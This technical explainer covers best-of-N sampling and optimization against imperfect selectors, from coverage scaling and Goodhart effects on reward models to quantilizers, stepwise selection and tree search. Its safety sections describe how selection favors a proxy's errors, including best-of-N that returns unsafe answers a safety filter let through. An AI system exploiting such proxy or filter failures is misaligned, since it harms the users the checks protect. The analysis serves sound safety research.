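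Brown and colleagues found a rough version of this exchange rate for whole benchmarks. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of k, the curves for models from the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. A sideways shift on that scale means the weaker model needs a constant multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage.

Whether those extra samples are worthwhile depends on their price. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. These are 2024 models and prices. When both models used the same amount of compute to generate samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three benchmarks, but the larger model almost always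 had higher coverage on CodeContests.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also counted the compute used in training. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large that gave one answer per question. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. Let R be the number of tokens a model will generate in use divided by the number in its training data. For the same total compute, the small model can generate 14 + 39/R times as many tokens per question as the large one. That is about 16 times as many if the models are heavily used (R = 22) and about 260 times if they are lightly used (R = 0.16).

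The small model generally won on easy and medium MATH questions, especially when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra compute when answering helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better use of it. The 1/p rule predicts this, since a few hundred attempts are of little use when p is far below 1 in 1,000. Snell and colleagues also let the small model revise its answers or search step by step, which plain best-of-N does not allow. They did not count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

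In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), Song and Zheng measured how many more samples a model needs after parts of it are removed. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, of which only a few are active for each token. They deleted some of the experts and gave each version of the model 2,048 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a competition for strong high-school students. The full model solved 29 of the problems at least once. It needed 20 samples per problem to reach 87% coverage, compared with 22 when half of the experts were gone and 1,319 when 80% were gone. Making up for the 80% deletion therefore took about 6 more bits of selection and 60 times as many generated tokens.

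Pass@1 predicted these numbers poorly. Two ways of choosing which half of the experts to delete gave models with pass@1 of 63.5% and 59.4%. Both models solved the same 29 problems, but the first needed 22 samples to reach 87% coverage and the second needed 58. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* notes that post-training often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

More sampling did not make up for every kind of damage. When Song and Zheng deleted half of the experts, coverage averaged over two math and two coding benchmarks stayed at the original level. When they instead narrowed every expert by half, which left a model almost the same size as the first, average coverage fell to 48% of the original, even with 2,048 samples per math problem and 512 per coding problem. The narrowed model uses less computation per token, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

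The damage was also uneven across problems. Narrowing the experts by 40% left coverage on AIME at 63%. If the same loss of pass@1 had made every problem harder by the same factor, coverage would have been 92%. A single estimate of how many extra samples make up for a worse generator can therefore be misleading, because the generator may need a few more samples on one problem and thousands more on another.

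The largest sample counts on AIME should be read with particular caution. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach 87% coverage with about 2,040 samples. The most heavily damaged model needed 1,319 samples to reach the same coverage. It clearly did better than guessing on most problems, but the last few it solved could have been lucky guesses, and Song and Zheng warn that a correct final answer can follow from invalid reasoning.

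## Selecting with a flawed measure of quality

Most selectors are much less reliable than the answer key for a math competition. A reward model's score, for example, is a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward that people care about. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest proxy reward, which favors good answers but also answers whose proxy reward is too high. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the same problem.

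### How the winner's error grows

Suppose each candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the selector's error. Suppose also that V and X are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Although a random candidate's error is zero on average, the winner's error is positive on average because candidates with positive errors are more likely to win.

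For normal variables, Gao and colleagues show that a high score splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

average quality at score u = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here, quality and error contribute equally to the winning score on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 draws has an average score of 3.55, with about 1.77 from quality and 1.77 from error. The best of a million averages 6.88, with 3.44 from each. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead, only a fifth of the winning score would come from quality, and the best of a million would have an average score of 10.9 and an average quality of 2.2.

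The errors also increase the number of draws needed. In the even case, the flawed selector needs a million draws to reach a quality of 3.44, while a perfect selector would need about 2,000. Counted as log₂ N, that is 20 bits of selection instead of 11.

Still, drawing more samples never lowers the winner's expected quality in this model, because that quality is a fixed share of the expected winning score, which rises with N. If true quality falls as N grows, the errors must be either non-normal or related to quality.

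### The "gold" reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far true quality falls, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy as the selector and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

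The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d(α − βd) = α·√KL − β·KL

The score is measured relative to a single draw, and α and β depend on the proxy model. The first term resembles the square-root law for error-free selection, and the second subtracts a fixed amount for every nat of KL divergence. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

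If α is four times β, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and falls back to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Halving β would double the highest gain and move the peak to 16 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. They then tested it on a new run with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. The fit is therefore more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the data.

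Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped too, though proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Increasing the generator's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, however, barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Independent normal errors can't make quality decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the selector's errors on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Best-of-N with a large N then selects answers so long that the rule no longer holds. These errors depend on the answer's content, so they can push quality below its starting level.

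The experiment leaves out the error that comes from differences between the gold model's scores and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so they may share errors that a human judge would not make.

### What later experiments found

Later researchers replaced the gold model with tasks that have checkable answers. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, best-of-N with the OASST reward model first raised accuracy on GSM8K and then lowered it as N grew. A better reward model helps. In the logged-data study, best-of-256 with Skywork-Reward-V2 improved all three generators on GSM8K. But *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used a reward model from the same Skywork family on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, and accuracy declined within 48 draws while the reward score kept rising. A value of N that is safe on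 one task may therefore be too large on another, even with similar reward models.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select at the time of answering. That can't be true of every selector, since the normal model above has no fall. Whether a fall occurs depends on how the errors are distributed.

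If the answers are short enough to compare, voting can recover some of the accuracy that best-of-N loses. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model often doesn't find the right answer reliably. Their method draws many smaller batches from the candidates already generated, takes the highest-scoring answer in each batch and returns the one chosen most often. If best-of-16 is right 45% of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers, the right answer will usually win this vote.

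### When a few scores are wildly wrong

Even errors that have nothing to do with quality can cancel everything that selection gained. Suppose a selector scores most answers perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 triggers a glitch that adds an enormous random bonus. Any glitched answer beats every normal one, and the largest bonus wins when there are several. The winner is then an answer of average quality whenever the batch contains a glitch. With normally distributed quality, the averages are:

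| Draws (N) | Chance of no glitch in the batch | Quality with a perfect selector | Quality with the glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

Best-of-10,000 moves the distribution by 8.2 nats and gains nothing, because all of the selection goes into finding the largest bonus.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of these outputs returns to its level before selection. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential (the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition). An extreme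 proxy score then most likely comes from one extreme error combined with ordinary quality.

The result reverses when the errors have light tails, meaning that large errors become rare faster than any exponential, as with normal or bounded errors. Average quality then grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that selection achieves nothing, not that it does worse than a single draw. Errors that are independent of quality can't lower the average, because for any given error a better answer scores higher and is more likely to be selected. Selection can do worse than a single draw only if the errors are related to quality, as in the example of overlong answers.

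The favorable result for light tails also depends on independence. Suppose that quality is standard normal, and that the selector makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average but judges all other answers perfectly. This selector is more accurate than one that makes the same errors on every answer. Yet as the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers it selects approaches only 1, while the average for the less accurate selector grows without limit. This happens because excellent answers are scored without error, so nearly all of the very high scores come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues also warn that some natural ways of relaxing independence make their result false.

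Kwa and colleagues investigated whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed. Errors are hard to observe directly, so they looked at scores instead. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the best of these in 1% of responses would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so it was nothing like the glitch above. This is mildly reassuring about best-of-N with thousands of draws. But a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a one-in-a-million glitch, which best-of-a-million would find 63% of the time.

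### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

Best-of-N has only one setting, and N controls both how many good answers the batch contains and how many chances the selector has to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues prove that this can be a serious handicap. They measure the selector's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true ones on the generator's own answers. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a good target distribution by at most

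C/N + √N · ε

The first term is the earlier limit for an accurate selector, with C measuring coverage. The second term comes from the selector's errors. Because likelihood ratios are capped, selection can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of N, and the typical error by at most a factor of √N.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best balance is about 100 draws, where each term is 0.1. No method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C · ε, here 0.03. Reducing ε tenfold would reduce this limit tenfold but improve the guarantee for best-of-N less than fivefold. A tighter analysis could not close this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage in which best-of-N falls short by roughly ε^(2/3), which is much more than ε when ε is small.

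Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs of N. It multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that is zero up to some cutoff score λ and rises in a straight line above it:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The setting β controls how cautious the method is. It uses one batch of answers to find the λ that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then draws a second batch and accepts each answer with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one accepted. No answer becomes more than roughly 1/β times as likely, however large N is, so extra draws make the sampling more accurate without giving the selector more room for mistakes. With the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee, and its guarantee never gets worse as N grows.

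Sriraman and Block object to how this analysis measures success. Doubling every proxy score changes ε but not which candidate wins. Reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so it isn't clear that a true numerical score exists. Sriraman and Block instead measure the selector's error by how often it misranks two random answers from the generator, and success by win rate.

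Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that sample answers and score them. The proof uses the same cap to show that if the selector misjudges a fraction e of ordinary pairs, it misjudges at most a fraction N·e of the pairs that match a winner with an ordinary answer. The guarantee requires a very accurate selector. If the selector misjudges one pair in five, N·e reaches 1 at five draws, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

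The two results are consistent. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal. The two measures differ when it matters how much better one answer is than another. If 1% of answers are disastrous, they lower the win rate by at most one percentage point but can ruin the average reward. Win rate therefore seems reasonable for comparing essays but a poor choice for plans that could do lasting damage.

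In practice, best-of-N often does well. Sriraman and Block point out that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-N with the optimal N mostly beat InferenceTimePessimism, either in quality or in the number of draws. But the optimal N depends on the selector's error and on coverage, which are usually unknown and can differ from prompt to prompt.

Sriraman and Block therefore offer a variant that doesn't get worse with more draws. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M by proxy score. With M = 100, it picks from the top 100 of 10,000 answers or the top 10,000 of a million, so the selection pressure stays the same as N grows. The user still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

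In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of caution varies by prompt. Their method moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. At one setting of the strength, a candidate with a score of 1 is about 148 times as likely to win as one with a score of 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times as likely under weights halfway between the two, and 1.8 times as likely under linear weights.

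To choose between them, the method measures how close the top scores in a batch are to the maximum. If high scores are rare, it selects aggressively to avoid missing them. If many candidates score near the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, it selects less aggressively. *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "heavy tail" differently, to describe the tail of the error, where the values are extreme.

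Hsu and colleagues tested *Best-of-Tails* with up to 1,024 draws on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice test MMLU, using three generators and four reward models. As the number of draws grew, Best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism. Its estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws. It also uses only the proxy scores, which aren't enough to tell whether a selector is accurate, because an accurate selector and an inaccurate one can produce the same pattern of scores.

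### The cap on harm and quantilizers

The cap that limits what selection can add also makes it safer, because selecting from N samples can raise an outcome's probability from p to at most N·p. Average damage also grows by at most a factor of N. If a random plan from the generator does $1 of damage on average, the plan selected from 100 does at most $100 on average, whatever the selector rewards. This bound requires that damage never be negative, since benefits could otherwise offset large harms in the original average.

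Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea to propose quantilizers as safer AI agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution, which could be the actions a person might take. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. No other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score, because the quantilizer makes every top action as likely as the limit allows. With the same 100-fold limit, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% returns an action at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on average, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. The variant by Sriraman and Block is in effect a quantilizer.

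*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares selecting with a flawed measure to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very probably fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible for a flawed measure may end up choosing only among bad ones.

One objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they could build a maximizer and hand the task to it, since that would be good enough too. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If people would almost never respond to the task by building such a system, the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability, and choosing from the top 1% raises that probability at most 100-fold.

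### When the cap is little comfort

The cap helps only if p is small, and a proxy can fail here too. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that remove candidates with a learned safety filter and then pick the one with the highest reward among the rest. Suppose 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, and unsafe answers score higher because they comply more fully with harmful requests. A single answer that passes the filter is then safe 99% of the time, but with 100 candidates left after filtering, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time because selection favors the filter's mistakes.

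Showing that p is small is also difficult. If testers draw 10,000 answers and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.03%. At that rate, best-of-1,000 could return a disaster 26% of the time. Lowering the cap for best-of-1,000 to one in a thousand requires p to be at most one in a million, and showing that takes about 3 million draws with no disasters.

Even at the earlier example's limit of one disaster per million selections, a service that makes ten million selections a day could return ten disasters a day. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where choices follow one another.

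The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. A generator that imitates people also imitates their harmful actions, and a generator trained by reinforcement learning may already favor plans that exploit its reward. The cap limits how much selection can add to these risks, but it doesn't remove the risks already in the generator.

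Finally, the cap limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of the system's planning and not only the harmful part. How much performance is lost depends on how rare the good plans are. If one plan in 100 is excellent and one in a billion is disastrous, 500 draws include an excellent plan more than 99% of the time, while the chance of returning a disaster stays below one in a million. If excellent plans are as rare as disastrous ones, any N large enough to make drawing an excellent plan likely makes drawing a disastrous one equally likely, and avoiding disaster then depends on how accurately the selector can tell them apart.

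## Selecting at every step of a plan

Instead of waiting for a finished plan, a selector can choose among several possible first steps, then among several ways to continue from the chosen one, and so on. The single-shot limit applies to each choice, but the limits add up across steps, so selection can move a long plan much further from what the generator would normally produce. The drawback is that the selector has to judge unfinished plans.

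### Blockwise best-of-N

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to text. The language model writes N short continuations, called blocks, of equal token length, and the selector keeps the best one. The model then writes N more blocks from the extended text, and this repeats until a selected block ends the answer. If one block is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-N.

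The limit follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a plan is the probability of its first step, times the probability of its second step given the first, and so on. With p for the generator and q for the distribution after stepwise selection, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore a sum over the T steps:

log( q(x)/p(x) ) = Σₜ log( q(xₜ | earlier steps) / p(xₜ | earlier steps) )

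Averaging both sides over the selected plans turns each term into the average KL divergence at one step. At that step the selector picks one of N independent draws from the generator's distribution, given the steps already chosen. The single-shot bound holds whatever those earlier steps were, so

KL(q from p) ≤ T · ( log N − (N−1)/N )

Beirami and colleagues prove this for outputs of varying length, where T becomes the average number of blocks in the selected outputs. Their proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Favoring long answers raises the limit, because longer answers involve more selections.

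### A 100-step plan

Suppose a generator writes a 100-step plan, and a selector picks the best of 10 candidates at each step. The generator writes 1,000 steps in total, as many as in 10 whole plans. But the limit on the shift is 140 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for picking the best of 10 whole plans. Whole-plan selection would need about 10⁶¹ plans to have the same limit.

To see what this can buy, suppose that each step has an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, and that the plan works only if all 100 are sound. If the selector always recognizes a sound step, the results are:

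| Method | Steps generated | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Best of 10 whole plans | 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Best of 10 at each step | 1,000 | 91% |

The actual shift in the last row is about 69 nats, roughly half the limit, because selection can at most double the chance of a sound step.

Selecting at every step has a smaller but still large advantage when a plan's quality is the sum of its steps' scores. If each of 100 steps contributes an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10. Choosing the best of 10 whole plans then gains 15.4 points on average, while choosing the best of 10 at each step gains 1.54 points per step, or 154 in total. This agrees with the square-root law, since the divergence is a hundred times larger and the spread is the same, which makes the gain ten times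 larger.

Stepwise selection works here even with a poor selector. If the selector's error on each step varies as much as the step's true quality, the gain is still 109 points. A perfect selector choosing among whole plans would need more than 10²⁵ plans to match that.

### The value function

In these examples the selector could measure the quality of each step right away. More often a step's quality depends on where it leads, so the selector needs a value function. The usual value function gives the average final score if the generator completes the plan from that step without further selection.

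Mudgal and colleagues trained value functions in two ways. In the first, they had the generator finish many texts, scored them, and trained a model to predict the final score from the unfinished text. In the second, they trained the model so that its prediction for an unfinished text equals its average prediction one token later, using real scores only for finished texts.

With an exact value function V, stepwise sampling can reproduce a target distribution perfectly. Suppose the target consists of the generator's own successful plans, so V is the chance of success. The sampler should then choose each step with probability

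p(xₜ | earlier steps) · V(plan including xₜ) / V(plan before xₜ)

When we multiply these probabilities over the whole plan, the intermediate V terms cancel. For a successful plan, the product is p(x) divided by the overall chance of success, which is the plan's probability in the target distribution.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed to select at every step with that needed to sample whole outputs until one succeeds. The computation for stepwise sampling depends on the largest likelihood ratio at any single step, which can be 2 when the ratio for the whole output is 2 to the power of the number of steps. For the plan that needs 100 sound steps, drawing each step until it is sound takes about 200 single-step draws on average, while drawing whole plans until one works takes about 10³⁰ plans.

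But an exact value function usually takes too much computation. Suppose a lock has 100 switches and opens for only one setting. An exact value function would give zero to any partial setting with a wrong switch, which would make stepwise selection quick. But computing that function would require finding the combination first. Someone trying to estimate the value of one position of the first switch by setting the other switches at random would need around 10³⁰ attempts before the lock opened even once.

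An exact value function for the generator can also misrank steps, because it leaves out the selection still to come. Suppose first step A always leads to a score of 60, while first step B leads to 0 or 100 with equal probability, depending on the second step. The value function gives A a value of 60 and B a value of 50. But if the selector will also choose the best of 10 second steps, B's expected score rises to about 99.9.

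### When early steps reveal nothing

Now suppose each of the 100 steps is a random whole number from 0 to 999, and a plan succeeds if the sum of its numbers ends in 000. After any 99 steps, exactly one value of the last number works. Every unfinished plan therefore has the same 0.1% chance of success, and even an exact value function can't distinguish between them. Choosing the best of 10 at each step succeeds 1% of the time, because only the last choice affects the outcome. Picking the best of 10 whole plans has the same success rate, so selecting at every step gains nothing.

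A selector with a mistaken value function could still move the distribution a long way. If it picked the largest number at each of the first 99 steps, it would add about 139 nats and leave the chance of success at 1%.

A value estimate that lags one step behind can be useless for selecting steps. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each step is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final reward rises with the number of ones. Their estimate is the correct value from one step earlier. It is never off by more than a factor of two, but it doesn't depend on the step the sampler is choosing, so all candidates get the same score and the output is no better than the generator's own. Over 100 steps, that means 50 ones on average, while picking the best of 10 whole plans by their final reward would give about 58.

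### How errors build up

Even a small error can matter if the selector repeats it at every step. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a text may contain the letters a and b but not c. The value function is exact except that it is too high for texts ending in a. If it is 10% too high, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 100 letters then has about 2 extra a's, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is about 5. A text of 10,000 letters has about 238 extra, nearly five standard deviations. Every text still avoids c, but selection has added about 11 nats of KL divergence unrelated to the objective.

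Errors in judging whether a step is correct can do more damage. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies models that check mathematical reasoning step by step, distinguishes under-critical mistakes, where the checker accepts a wrong step, from over-critical ones, where it rejects a correct step. Accepting a wrong step can ruin the plan, while rejecting a correct one mainly requires extra draws when the generator can try again.

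Suppose a plan has 100 steps, half of all candidate steps are right, and the generator keeps drawing candidates for each step until the checker accepts one. If the checker accepts every right step and 10% of wrong ones, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, but all 100 are right only 0.007% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right rises to 37% if the checker accepts 1% of wrong steps, and to 90% if it accepts 0.1%. Even the least accurate of these checkers does far better than unaided generation, but long plans need very accurate checkers.

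One remedy is to let the sampler erase tokens it has already chosen. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which moves at random through the tree of unfinished texts by adding or erasing a token, with the value function influencing both kinds of move. A value estimate that arrives one step late is then useful again, because the sampler can erase the last token if the estimate shows it was a mistake. VGB sampled more accurately than simpler stepwise methods on tasks that included generating balanced brackets and Python test cases. The limit of T times the single-step bound no longer applies directly, because the sampler can reconsider the same step many times.

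*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measured how much it helps to go back when a trained language model has made a mistake on the next token. Sampling again from the point of the mistake gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Erasing one more token first raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. The problem often began several tokens before the visible mistake, so choosing the next token more carefully could not have fixed it.

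### Stepwise selection in language models

Mudgal and colleagues' experiments show how much the value function matters. In the first, the reward was the length of a reply, and blockwise selection with N = 6 matched the length and divergence of best-of-50. The formulas they used to estimate divergence give a limit of 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 for each best-of-6 block, so three blocks have roughly the same total limit as best-of-50. Blockwise selection did much worse with the value function they trained directly on final scores, which made noisier predictions of length.

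In the second experiment, Mudgal and colleagues aimed for helpful and harmless replies, which are harder to predict. Given pairs of finished replies, their value functions picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Blockwise selection beat the reinforcement learning methods but did worse than ordinary best-of-N at the same divergence, and shorter blocks generally did worse still. Part of this disadvantage may come from the measurement, because the researchers used the upper bound for blockwise divergence. That bound is too high when blocks repeat, which is more likely when they are short.

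A more recent method also saves much less than one might expect from the 100-step arithmetic. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) select at each step with an estimated value function and adjust how readily they accept a candidate based on the text so far. They tested this on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which produces text through a series of refinements instead of writing from left to right. With a fixed prompt, the method matched the results of best-of-N with 20–40% fewer calls to the model. They also prove a limit on the damage from errors in the value function. If the error is equally large at every step, this limit grows with the square root of the number of steps.

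### Tree search with a learned proposal distribution

Blockwise selection relies on a single estimate of each candidate's value. Tree search improves that estimate by exploring what could follow each candidate. A well-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) reports that the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

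As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs for any board position. The first gives a probability for each legal move, which serves as the proposal distribution, and the second estimates the chance of winning, which serves as the value function. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that have done well and moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the value of every move that led there. After the opening, the program plays the move that the simulations chose most often.

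The limit of log 1,600 does not apply here, because the 1,600 simulations are not independent draws from the proposal distribution and the search can consider any legal move. When the search settles on one move, the shift is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network originally gave that move. A move with a probability of 25% adds 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1% adds 6.6. A long search may add only a few bits to each move, but 100 moves at 2 bits each add 200 bits over a game.

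These bits help only if the program evaluates positions well. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that the search improves on the network's own move choices as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. AlphaZero, a later program that applied the same approach to chess and other games, also trains its network to imitate the search results, which changes the moves it proposes in future games.

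### What search adds to playing strength

AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than when it chose moves from the same network's probabilities alone, according to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in a game, so a 2,000-point lead corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1. Researchers can only infer such odds from games among players of intermediate strength.

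Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the effect in chess, using AlphaZero and the similar program Leela Chess Zero. They tested each program with its move probabilities alone, with its value function alone (choosing the move that led to the best position), and with a search of 400 simulations:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value function only | With search |
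|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's move probabilities and 566 to Leela's. But Leela's value function without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can replace much of the search. The two programs differ in size and training, so comparisons between them are less exact than comparisons within a row.

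*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for comparing this with drawing more independent samples. It extends the earlier win rate of N/(N+1) to two batches of attempts. If no scores tie, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n+m). The odds are n to m, so the Elo lead is 400·log₁₀(n/m). Independent sampling therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the distribution of scores.

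*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the Go program KataGo is about 325 points stronger with 8 simulations per move than with no search, and about 1,762 points stronger with 512. Independent sampling would give gains of 361 and 1,084 points. Between 8 and 512 simulations, KataGo gained about 800 points per tenfold increase, twice the rate for independent sampling. The comparison is rough because a game depends on many moves, while the figures for independent sampling assume one score per attempt.

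Search and training can also substitute for each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search at the same playing strength, until there was no search left to remove. This surprised Jones, who had expected compute to help much more in search than in training, because search only has to improve the choice in one position while training has to improve choices across all of them. However, a program only has to be trained once, but it has to search at every move.

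### Agents that make many decisions

An agent can gain bits in the same way without planning ahead, by selecting each action from several candidates. The world's responses between actions don't affect the calculation. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the world's responses. Selection changes only how the agent chooses, so the probabilities of the responses cancel in the likelihood ratio. With best-of-10 at each of 1,000 decisions, the limit is about 1,400 nats.

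The cap on harm loosens in the same way. Choosing once among N candidates can multiply the probability of a harmful outcome by at most N, but choosing at each of T steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by up to N^T. Suppose a disaster takes ten specific actions in a row, each of which the generator proposes 10% of the time. The generator alone causes it once in ten billion runs, and picking the best of 10 complete runs causes it at most once in a billion. Choosing among 10 candidates at every step, with a selector that favors each of these actions, causes it 1.4% of the time.

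An agent may not keep improving as it works, even though the limit rises. Liu and colleagues gave four language-model agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 automatically scored problems. Early in a session, several of them improved faster than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. Later, all four fell below that rate in the results pooled over all problems, so starting over and keeping the best result would have been a better use of additional tokens. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

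## Changing the proposals between rounds of selection

Best-of-N uses its scores only to pick a winner, so the next batch comes from the same proposal distribution as the last. If each new batch instead consists of attempts to improve on the previous winner, the log N limit still applies to each round, but the limits add up over many rounds. They also add up when a selector chooses each step of a plan, but then the selector has to judge unfinished work. When each round starts from the previous winner, the selector scores complete outputs every time.

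### Cumulative selection in evolution

A row of 100 coins is scored by its number of heads. The best of a million random rows has about 74 heads, and getting all heads this way takes about 10³⁰ rows. A second method starts from a row with 50 heads. Each round makes 100 copies of the current row, turns over one random coin in each copy, and keeps the highest-scoring row, which may be the original. Most rounds add one head, so reaching 100 takes about 51 rounds, or 5,100 copies.

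With N candidates per round, the winner after T rounds comes from one of N^T possible lines of descent, and each line taken alone is a series of T unselected changes. Selection therefore makes any outcome at most N^T times as likely as it would be after T unselected changes, so the limit on the shift over T rounds is T · log N. In the coin example, each round picks one of 101 rows and can add up to 6.7 bits.

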